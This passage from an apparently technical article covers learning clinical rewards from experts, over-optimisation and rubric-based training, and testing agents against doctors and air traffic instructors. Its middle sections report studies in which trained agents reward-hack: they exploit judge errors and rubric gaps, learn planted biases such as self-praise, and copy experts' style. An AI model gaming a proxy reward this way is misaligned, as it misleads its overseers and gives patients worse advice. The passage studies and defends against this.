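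Benac and colleagues would explain the decisions to give the 25 patients treatment A by a missing reading, while pruning could remove those decisions as errors. The charts are consistent with either starting assumption, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument predicts. To choose between them, a developer could give doctors a mixed sample of removed and retained stays, without revealing the outcomes or which stays were removed. The doctors would say whether each decision was reasonable and what might have justified it. If they defend the removed decisions about as often as the retained ones, the developer should put the removed stays back.

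### Checks before using an inferred reward

Five checks can expose most of these problems, and the first two need no doctors.

1. **Recover a known reward.** The developer writes down a reward, simulates doctors who follow it, and runs IRL on the simulated charts. The developer then repeats the test with doctors who use a different discount factor or a reading that the charts omit. If the inferred reward ranks treatments wrongly here, a good fit to real charts is no reassurance.
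2. **Refit under other assumptions.** The developer varies the discount factor, the transition model and the length of a time step, then compares the treatments that each reward recommends. Comparing the weights is misleading because, as Skalse and Abate point out, two rewards can be numerically close and rank policies in opposite orders.
3. **Predict decisions under different conditions.** Charts from a hospital with another drug, or from after a change of equipment, can separate rewards that fit the original data equally well. The developer should update the transition model for the new conditions but leave the reward alone.
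4. **Look for missing information.** Where predictions are worst, doctors can note at the bedside what decided their choice. If the same unrecorded fact keeps appearing, the hospital should start recording it before anyone trains an agent for those cases.
5. **Ask about cases where the rewards disagree.** In the potential-shaping example, one question would be enough: which treatment would you give if fluids brought pressure into range for 70% of patients? Doctors who switch to fluids want the blood pressure, and those who keep choosing the vasopressor have some other reason for using it.

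Several rewards may pass all five checks. If they all lead to the same treatment, the developer can use any of them for that decision. If two of them lead to different treatments, the agent should show the doctor both options until new data rule out one of the rewards.

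## Training the agent without exploiting the learned reward

A learned reward is a proxy reward, whether it comes from comparisons or from IRL. An action can score highly because the treatment is good or because the reward overestimates its value, and training favours the action equally in both cases. The developer therefore has to limit how much training changes the agent, or which actions the agent can take.

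### The penalised objective

Most developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the imitation policy that they trained first on the experts' decisions. In one situation $s$, training then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)\;-\;\lambda\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

The first sum is the expected learned reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two policies are identical and grows as the agent chooses actions that the reference policy rarely takes. The closeness penalty, $\lambda$, sets how much reward the agent must gain to justify moving away from the reference policy.

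The best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\lambda}}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_b\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid s)\,e^{r(s,b)/\lambda}$$

Taking logarithms of $\pi^*$ gives $r=\lambda\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\lambda\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves $\lambda\log Z(s)$ minus $\lambda$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximises the objective. Training therefore multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. For a language model's written answers, training can only approximate this solution.

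#### A worked example

Suppose that for one kind of chart, doctors gave fluids 60% of the time, a normal dose of vasopressor 38% of the time and a very high dose 2% of the time. The reward model scores these actions 0, 1 and 3. Their true values are 0, 1 and −2, but the developer doesn't know that.

With $\lambda=1$, the three weights are $0.60\times e^0=0.60$, $0.38\times e^1=1.03$ and $0.02\times e^3=0.40$. Dividing by their total gives probabilities of 0.295, 0.508 and 0.197. The learned score is $0.508\times1+0.197\times3=1.10$, and the true value is $0.508\times1-0.197\times2=0.11$.

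| Closeness penalty | Chance of the very high dose | Learned score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2% | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| λ = 2 | 7% | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| λ = 1 | 20% | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| λ = 0.5 | 70% | 2.35 | −1.16 |

As $\lambda$ falls, the true value rises a little, to about 0.36 near $\lambda=3.5$, then returns to its starting value at $\lambda=2$. A small amount of training helps because it moves some patients from fluids to the normal dose. A developer who sees only the learned score would pick the policy at $\lambda=0.5$, which is the worst in the table.

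#### Why rare actions cause the most trouble

Reward models tend to make their largest errors on actions that are rare in the expert data, because they have few examples to learn from. These errors barely lower accuracy on ordinary tests. For example, if the developer draws pairs of different treatments from the reference policy, only about 8% of the pairs include the very high dose, so a reward model that got all of those wrong could still be about 92% accurate.

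Training then magnifies the error. The reward model overrates the very high dose by 5, which makes the dose's weight too large by a factor of $e^{5/\lambda}$, or about 12 at $\lambda=2$ and 148 at $\lambda=1$. If the reward model had underrated a rare action by the same amount, the agent would have avoided that action, and little would have changed.

The problem is worse when each decision affects the next. The agent values an action partly by the best action available an hour later, so overestimating the later action also inflates the value of the earlier one. Suppose two treatments are both worth 0 and the agent's estimate of each is 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. The larger estimate is then 0.5 too high on average, and over ten hours such errors could add up to 5. An agent in a simulator would try the overrated action and see that its estimate was too high. *From Robotics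 to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points out that an agent trained only on old records cannot do this, so the overestimate persists and spreads to earlier decisions.

### How over-optimisation develops

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the standard measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of these pairs and optimised language models against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

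They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is used. In the blood-pressure example, best-of-$n$ with four proposals from the reference policy selects the very high dose 8% of the time and raises the true value to 0.64. With 20 proposals, it selects that dose a third of the time and the true value falls to about zero. The size of the reward model's error doesn't affect these results as long as the model ranks the very high dose first.

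Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fitted the gold score well. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(k_1-k_2 d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(k_1-k_2\log d)$$

The constant $k_1$ sets how fast the score rises at first, and $k_2$ sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The two methods have different constants. For best-of-$n$, the score peaks at $d=k_1/(2k_2)$. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

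Random noise in the learned reward cannot explain the fall in true reward. If the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. More training would still help, but by less than the learned reward indicates. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as one concentrated in unusual actions.

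More data and larger reward models improved the results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. That threshold comes from general language tasks and older models, so it may not hold in medicine. Still, many expert panels would struggle to supply 2,000 comparisons.

The widely used closeness penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It made the score level off earlier, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their gold standard was also a model that made no labelling mistakes, so it was much more consistent than a panel of doctors would be.

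Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) extend this result in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* by adding the amount of preference data to the formula. They report that their version explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their tests. They too used a large model in place of people.

Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the solution above so that the policy itself defines an implicit reward, $\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Training raises this reward for preferred answers relative to rejected ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that such methods over-optimise in much the same way as those with a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

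### Training on a rubric

Developers of language-model agents often use a rubric and a judge model instead of a reward model. At each training step, the agent writes several answers to the same question. The judge model decides which of the rubric's criteria each answer meets, and the answer's reward is the combined weight of those criteria divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The agent can exploit either the judge model's mistakes or gaps in the rubric.

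#### Mistakes by the judge model

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems. ("Reward hacking" means raising a proxy reward without doing the task better.) They trained a small language model on medical and science questions, with two main runs in each field that differed only in the judge model. They compared the judges with a reference panel of three stronger language models from different companies. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92%. No clinicians marked the trained model's answers.

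Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

The share probably didn't rise only because of random marking errors, which make up more of the new credits once an agent stops improving, even if the judge gets no worse. The weak judge's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off, and the share did not rise in the runs with the strong judge. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the medical agent trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge kept its gain.

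The marking errors were of three kinds. The examples apply them to the blood-pressure agent.

| Kind of error | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for part of a criterion | 36% | The criterion asks for a vasopressor and a check within an hour, and the answer mentions only the drug. |
| Credit for something the answer does not state | 35% | The criterion asks for the reason for the drug, and the judge infers one from the context. |
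| Loose matching | 29% | The criterion asks for a specific blood-pressure target, and the answer just recommends monitoring. |

One language model diagnosed the 53,447 errors and another sorted them by type, so the percentages are approximate. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that a better judge makes the same kinds of mistakes less often.

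Using models as the reference matters most for the strong judge's results. In a separate test against medical experts' marks, the strong judge scored 80.2 out of 100 on a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight, and the panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. Since the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did, some of the 15% to 21% may be the panel's mistakes. The weak judge scored 76.3, so the gap between the two judges looks real.

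#### Gaps in the rubric

Accurate marking did not solve the second problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel models preferred the trained agent's answers on 86% of prompts when they marked with the rubric. When the same models compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

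The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to errors or content it should avoid. Listing facts that belong in a good answer is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. An agent can gain points by adding material, and this agent's answers did become longer and contain more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the weights.

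*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to how developers add up rubric points. Suppose a rubric for a patient in shock has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is to start a vasopressor now. A plan that omits the drug but meets eight other criteria scores 0.8, while a plan that starts the drug and meets four others scores 0.5. Equal weighting lets a plan make up for missing the most important decision by meeting easier criteria.

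In the study, training raised a small model's score on medical rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether an emergency referral was clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. For the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. A language model marked the responses against these criteria.

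Two judge models that were given no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of pairs, in line with Mahmoud and colleagues. In science, however, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, so judging without a rubric is not a dependable substitute for an expert's opinion.

#### Which biases an agent finds

Nobody knows in advance which biases a real judge model has, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known ones in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They gave answers a bonus for particular words, a fixed format, good wishes or self-praise, and tracked the score with and without the bonus. The agent learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478.

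Exploitation started earlier when the rewarded feature was already common in good answers. Self-praise had no benefit beyond the bonus, so it took longer to emerge, but it did the most damage. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training raised that score to 47.4 without an added bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus. If the same pattern holds for blood-pressure advice, the agent should discover a bias towards detailed plans early, because good plans are often detailed.

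### Copying the experts' style

An agent can also learn experts' writing style instead of their knowledge. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied this in models that answer questions about medical images, in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*. Developers in this field often label the reference answer as better than the model's own by default, as Google did for some of AMIE's training pairs. The reference answers tend to be shorter, so a pair that should teach the model that a shadow is in the left lung, not the right, also teaches it that short answers are better.

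With DPO, the model learned to match the length of the reference answers. It got better at ranking the preferred answer above the rejected one, which a developer might take as progress, but its medical accuracy hardly changed. On open-ended questions from SLAKE, a dataset about medical scans, accuracy rose only from 47.5% to 47.8% with training. The researchers call this stylistic reward hacking.

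Results on chest X-ray reports support the same conclusion. The researchers compared how much reward three training methods gave to the medical words in each correct report. DPO gave the most in only 14% of reports, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Their own method, which rewards only the words that differ between two nearly identical answers, gave the most in 59%.

A panel can mistake this failure for success. If doctors write short, confident notes, an agent that copies that style will seem more expert, and a hurried reader may trust it more.

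### Safeguards and their costs

A closeness penalty limits how far the agent drifts, but it restrains good changes as well as bad ones. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a stronger penalty restored the score on the physicians' criteria only when it was strong enough to stop the agent from learning. The penalty is more valuable when the reward covers only a few words of an answer, because the rest can otherwise deteriorate. When Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues removed the penalty from their method, the quality score for X-ray reports fell from 80.7 to 58.4.

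#### A stronger judge

The clearest evidence is for using a better judge model. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, a better judge roughly halved the fall in overall quality, as judged without the rubric, but did nothing about what the rubric left out. A better judge can be expensive to run, because training needs a judgement for every answer at every step.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) limited costs by training the agent with a cheap judge and checking it every 20 steps with a judge that cost 20 times as much. On hard HealthBench questions, the agent's score from the expensive judge peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while its score from the cheap judge rose to 72%. A developer who runs such checks can keep the version that the expensive judge scored highest.

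#### Stopping at the right time

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no second judge. The agent writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the developer measures how probable the same agent finds those answers without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is

$$\Delta=\text{average of }\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x,C)\big]$$

where $x$ is the question, $C$ the rubric, and $y$ an answer written with the rubric in view. The logarithms are averages per token. The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the agent learns to write such answers unprompted.

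In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it could not be used to detect that peak. However, the practical benefit of using the gap was small. In tests with three model sizes, using the gap to decide when to stop gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when stopping at the training judge's highest score.

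The gap also misses whatever the rubric misses. In the medical run with the strong judge, it kept improving to the end, although judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. A developer can use the gap to detect that the agent has stopped learning the rubric, but not that the rubric is no longer a good guide.

#### Changing which criteria count

Rubric dropout removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step, and it drops the same criteria for every answer to a question. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing on the steps when that criterion is absent. The method adds no calls to the judge. Yang and colleagues averaged the expensive judge's scores over steps 400 to 600. Dropping about half the criteria raised this average for their largest model from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions.

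The medical gain could be due to chance. Most of the results come from single runs, but the researchers trained a smaller medical model twice with the same dropout setting, and the two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%. Without dropout, that model scored 23.2%. The science gain is more convincing, but dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. The peaks were similar with and without it, so a developer who can find the peak gains little from dropout.

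Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria ask for the same thing and the program drops each one independently on half of the steps, both are absent on only a quarter of the steps. A variant called block dropout removes similar criteria together, so both are absent on half of the steps. It scored higher in all six reported comparisons. For the smaller medical model, though, the comparison used the later run of each method, and block dropout scored lower in the earlier runs.

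Randomly dropping a criterion such as "do not exceed the maximum dose" also seems unwise. Yang and colleagues mention exempting essential criteria but did not test this.

#### Repairing the rubric first

A developer can look for exploitable gaps in the learned reward before training the agent. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Such a test would take little of a doctor's time and would have predicted what the trained agent went on to do.

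The study's remedy is to group the criteria into a few phases of care. A phase earns points only if the answer meets every criterion in it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent treatment. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Shortening the answers by 42% had not helped. *RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs rubrics before training, and presents this as a supplement to safeguards during training.

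#### Pairs in a matching style

To prevent stylistic reward hacking, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues built pairs from the model's own answers. A language model replaced only the medically wrong words, or introduced an error if the answer was right, so the two answers differed in medical content but hardly in style. These pairs are on-policy because they stay close to what the current policy would write. The researchers also tested pairs in which both answers followed the short reference style. The table gives accuracy after DPO on SLAKE and on VQA-RAD, a second set of questions about scans.

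| Pairs used for training | SLAKE | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer against the model's answer | 56.6% | 57.4% |
| Both in the short reference style | 62.1% | 61.2% |
| Both in the model's own style | 63.6% | 58.1% |

Matching the style clearly helped on SLAKE. On VQA-RAD, on-policy pairs added less than a point, and pairs in the reference style did better. These results support giving both answers the same style more strongly than they support using the model's own style. The main drawback is that someone must know exactly which words are wrong. A doctor correcting an agent's draft could identify them by changing as little as possible, instead of rewriting the draft in her own style.

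#### Limits on unsupported actions

None of these methods directly addresses the very high dose, which is dangerous because the records contain so little data on it. When an agent learns from patient charts, a developer can rule out actions that doctors seldom took in similar situations. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) does this for children on ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The program sorts situations into groups and counts how often clinicians took each action in each group. Where the count is below a threshold, the agent follows the pattern of the clinicians' decisions instead.

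In the worked example, 500 similar charts would contain about ten very high doses. A threshold of 25 occurrences would exclude that dose, leaving fluids and the normal dose. The true value would then be 0.63 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.82 at $\lambda=0.5$, so stronger training would help instead of doing harm. But the rule would also exclude the very high dose if it were the best treatment. Raising the threshold makes the agent safer and more like the doctors, and so less able to improve on them.

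A closeness penalty does not replace a count of how often the chosen treatment appears in the records. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a sepsis agent that draws several treatments from an imitation policy and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The number of treatments drawn limits how far the agent can move from the imitation policy, but the paper acknowledges that this limit does not guarantee enough recorded examples of the chosen treatment.

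Limiting single actions may also not be enough. A litre of fluid is an ordinary treatment, but a litre every hour for 12 hours could put a patient in a condition that appears nowhere in the records. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) criticises conservative Q-learning, a common method that lowers the estimated value of uncertain actions, for ignoring where a series of actions leads. It adds a limit that keeps the patient's predicted course close to the records, and a separate one based on medical knowledge of safe ranges. The second limit matters because a treatment can be common in the records and still be unsafe. The reported improvement was measured on old sepsis records, not on patients treated on the agent's advice.

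Where charts lack the necessary evidence, the developer can ask the panel for more comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did with their simulated robots. At $\lambda=1$, the very high dose would appear in about half of the pairs of different treatments drawn from the agent, compared with 8% at the start. Doctors would see the reward model's worst error within a few comparisons, and the developer could refit the reward before training any further. This works only if the doctors can tell from the chart that the dose is dangerous.

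## Testing whether the agent matches expert judgement

A high learned score does not show that the agent follows the target judgement, because training may have raised the score by exploiting errors in it. The developer needs to test the agent on new cases and compare its decisions with those of experts who were not involved in training, using pass marks set before anyone sees the results.

### A test plan

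The experts who judge the agent should not have supplied any of the comparisons, charts or rubric criteria that it learned from. Otherwise, the agent could pass the test by reproducing habits of theirs that other doctors do not share. The test cases should come from the hospitals that will use the agent and from a later period than the training data, and no patient should appear in both sets.

For each chart, the expert first writes down the treatment she would choose. She does this before seeing any advice because people often accept a workable suggestion, as some controllers in the follow-up to MUFASA admitted doing. She then sees two unlabelled plans, one from the agent and one from a doctor. She says whether each is acceptable, whether either could cause serious harm, and which she prefers. Someone edits both plans to the same format and a similar length so she can't recognise the agent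 by its style. At the end, she guesses which plans came from the agent. If experts guess correctly much more than half the time, the comparison was not blind.

The doctors' plans provide a baseline for judging the agent's. A 12% rejection rate for the agent's plans is worrying if experts reject 4% of the doctors' plans, but unremarkable if they reject 13%.

The developer should report routine, disputed and dangerous cases separately. Doctors outside the test panel sort the charts before anyone runs the agent. In a routine case, nearly all doctors would choose the same treatment and could easily correct a mistake. In a disputed case, competent doctors choose differently, so agreement with a majority of six out of ten is weak evidence of good judgement. It is more useful to check whether some of the panel would defend the agent's choice, and whether the agent takes the same side every time.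 In a dangerous case, a wrong choice could cause lasting harm before anyone noticed. Such cases are rare, so the developer has to collect extra ones, then weight them by their true frequency in any overall figure.

The developer should also run the agent with most of the chart removed. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, gave GPT-5 only the opening words of difficult diagnostic cases and had a judge model mark the answers. With about 40 words or fewer, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in a list of ten for 42% of cases, and its first choice was right in 12%. If the blood-pressure agent agrees with experts almost as often after reading one line of a chart as after reading all of it, that agreement does not show whether the agent can use the rest of the chart.

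### A good overall result with a dangerous gap

Suppose the agent and an expert each choose between fluids and a vasopressor for 200 charts, and they agree on 156 (78%, give or take about 6 points). Pairs of experts agree 76% of the time, so the agent looks as good as another expert. But the agent matched the expert on 152 of the 190 routine cases (80%) and only 4 of the 10 critical ones (40%).

The critical cases barely affect the overall agreement rate. If the agent had disagreed with the expert on all ten, it would still have agreed on 152 of 200 charts, or 76%, the same rate at which experts agree with each other.

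Ten cases are enough to cause concern but too few to show how serious the problem is, since the 95% interval around 40% runs from 12% to 74%. The developer should first check how often experts agree with one another on the same ten cases. If they agree on nine, the agent has probably missed something that experts notice. If they agree on only five or six, the cases are disputed as well as dangerous, and no agent could agree with every expert on them.

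More critical cases are needed even if the agent makes no mistakes on the first ten. If it makes no serious mistake in $n$ cases, the highest error rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

An agent that makes no errors in 10 test cases could still have an error rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 cases without an error, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

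The comparison between 78% and 76% is also fair only if both figures measure agreement with a single expert. Suppose the experts share the same settled judgements and each slips independently. By the earlier formula for repeat agreement, 76% agreement means that each expert slips on about 14% of charts. A sixth expert would then match the majority of five colleagues on about 84% of charts, because the majority slips less often than any one of them. An agent that matched the majority on 78% of charts would therefore be worse than a typical expert.

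### What a judge model's agreement with experts shows

Expert marking is slow, so developers often have a judge model mark the agent's answers and check the judge against experts on a sample. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas give the macro F1 of this grader as 0.709. To calculate it, researchers first work out an F1 score for each mark, "met" and "not met":

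$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of the model's "met" marks that the physicians also gave, and recall, $R$, is the share of the physicians' "met" marks that the model also gave. The same definitions apply to "not met". Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer mark counts as much as the common one. Since physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, a model that marked everything as met would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only 0.435.

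In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 examples before using the same grader on Google's AI search summaries. The grader predicted a physician's marks about as well as a second physician would, with a macro F1 of 0.707 against physicians, compared with 0.681 between physicians. If everyone marks 77% of criteria as met, these scores correspond to raw agreement of about 79% and 77%.

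#### Agreement with a noisy panel

As with repeat agreement, a model can match experts more closely than they match one another just by making fewer slips. In the example with 76% agreement, a model that always followed the shared judgement would match each expert on 86% of charts. If that judgement were wrong on a tenth of the charts, the model would make the same mistakes, and correcting them would lower its agreement with the experts.

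*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared scores from a panel of three language models with clinicians' scores on 56 pieces of medical writing. The intraclass correlation, which measures how closely sets of scores agree and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47 between the model panel and the clinicians and 0.43 among the clinicians.

The difference could easily be due to chance, because the 95% intervals run from 0.10 to 0.69 for the models and from 0.30 to 0.59 for the clinicians. The models also did better than the clinicians on only one of the two datasets. And the models had a statistical advantage, because averaging three scores removes some of the noise that remains in one clinician's score.

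Bedi and colleagues conclude that the panel is a valid stand-in for clinicians. But BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar a text's meaning is to that of a reference text, reached 0.44, also above the clinicians' figure. Exceeding that figure is therefore not enough to show that a method has better medical judgement than a doctor.

The same caution applies to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), in which ten models voted on whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. Their kappa with the majority of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The combined vote of ten models is steadier than one physician's judgement, and checking whether a fact is present is easier than judging a treatment.

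In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a model panel's scores for diagnoses had a correlation of 0.68 with those of the main expert panels, while a second human panel's had a correlation of only 0.40. The second figure is imprecise because the human panel scored just 30 cases, against 300 for the models. That panel may also have had different standards from the main panels. If so, the models were better at predicting the main panels' scores but not necessarily better at judging diagnoses.

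#### The choice of task and reference

Reported agreement depends heavily on how a study defines agreement with experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which agreement ranged from 66% to 96%. In one study, a judge model agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%. Agreeing with at least one expert is easier because, when experts are split, nearly any answer will match one of them.

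Results also vary by task. Buckley and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 with physicians on five sets of clinical cases. The table shows how often physicians' scores agreed with one another and how often the best of the three models agreed with physicians.

| Cases | Between physicians | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult published diagnoses | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Clinical reasoning exercises | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
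| Emergency department patients | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Treatment decisions | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

Picking the best model after seeing the results biases the comparison in the models' favour. On the landmark cases, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time, but Claude and GPT-5 agreed only 28% to 30% of the time. The shortfall was largest on treatment decisions, which are closest to the blood-pressure agent's work.

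Several judge models can agree with one another and still be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judge models all accepted more answers than the stricter of two clinicians did on the same 50 items. A developer can check for this by comparing pass rates as well as agreement. A judge may also be reliable on some criteria, such as whether an explanation is clear, but not on others, such as whether a dose is safe. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, and cites a comparison of five judge models in which even the best reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria.

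A developer can also train the judge on experts' marks, as Buckley and colleagues did with PrecepTron, a smaller model that a hospital can run on its own computers. Training on 93 marked answers from two landmark cases raised its agreement with physicians on such cases from 46% to 61%. A judge trained this way learns the panel's leniency along with its skill, which the researchers suggest may explain one doubtful pass. It can extend the panel's judgement to thousands of new answers without showing whether that judgement is right.

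### A regulated test for air traffic control agents

A judge model usually marks one written answer at a time, but an air traffic controller makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. The profession already has a way to examine that skill. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents with an adapted version of the basic course that NATS, a British air traffic control company, gives its trainees. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority regulates the course, and the course's exercises test legally required skills.

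The team tested two agents, neither of which had learned a reward from experts. Hawk follows rules based on training materials and interviews with experts. Falcon uses an optimisation program to search for efficient flight paths that keep aircraft apart and take them to their agreed exit points.

#### Design

In 15 workshops, controllers and instructors helped decide which parts of the course should apply to a machine. They kept four of the course's six areas of competence: safety, controlling, planning, and coordination with neighbouring sectors. They left out radio communication and human factors such as resilience after a mistake. The agents could practise on about 30 exercises, but three half-hour test exercises were hidden from them, as they are from trainees.

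An instructor watched each run, graded the agent on a four-point scale and wrote down the reasons. A separate assessor then read the three reports and gave each area a final grade of satisfactory or unsatisfactory. To pass, an agent needed a satisfactory grade in every area, so good coordination could not make up for unsafe control.

The researchers also checked whether the simulator and the graders were reliable. They replayed trainees' recorded instructions in the simulator, and in each exercise at least 92% of aircraft stayed close enough to their original paths to meet limits suggested by instructors. In a separate study, at least seven instructors graded each of 19 recordings, some of trainees and some of agents. Their scores had an average rank correlation of 0.59 and a Kendall's W of 0.64, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. This is moderate agreement, so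 a single instructor's grade remains uncertain. The instructors were about as consistent in grading agents as in grading trainees.

#### Results

The table shows whether the assessor found each agent good enough in each area.

| Agent and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
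| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both agents kept aircraft the required distance apart, which on this course is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, so they would have passed a test that only counted aircraft coming too close. They still failed on safety. Trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, and the assessor found several situations in which Falcon had not done this. The comments on Hawk listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

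The written reasons also helped the developers improve Hawk. In January, the assessor reported three cases in which aircraft missed their agreed exit levels. The developers changed the rules, and in August every aircraft reached its level.

Some of the instructors' standards could become automatic checks. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that simulates 15 minutes without further instructions before it accepts a plan. The same simulation could test the safety of any agent's instructions. Other standards are harder to quantify. The paper explains that controllers expect tidy headings and familiar traffic flows, while an optimised path can meet every formal constraint and still look erratic. This fits Falcon's results, since Falcon reached all its exit points but scored lower than Hawk on controlling.

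#### Limits

The trial covered three exercises per agent, in a fictional sector, at the first stage of a controller's training. The instructors were told which parts of the normal course did not apply to machines, so the final grading was probably not blind. Hawk's developers had also read the assessor's comments before the second round, so exercises unlike those in the first would be needed to show how far the improvement carries over. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), which describes the simulator, presents the training exercises as a complement to tests on real traffic. A pass would therefore have justified further testing but would not have been enough to let the agent control aircraft.

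### Advice that imitates the controller

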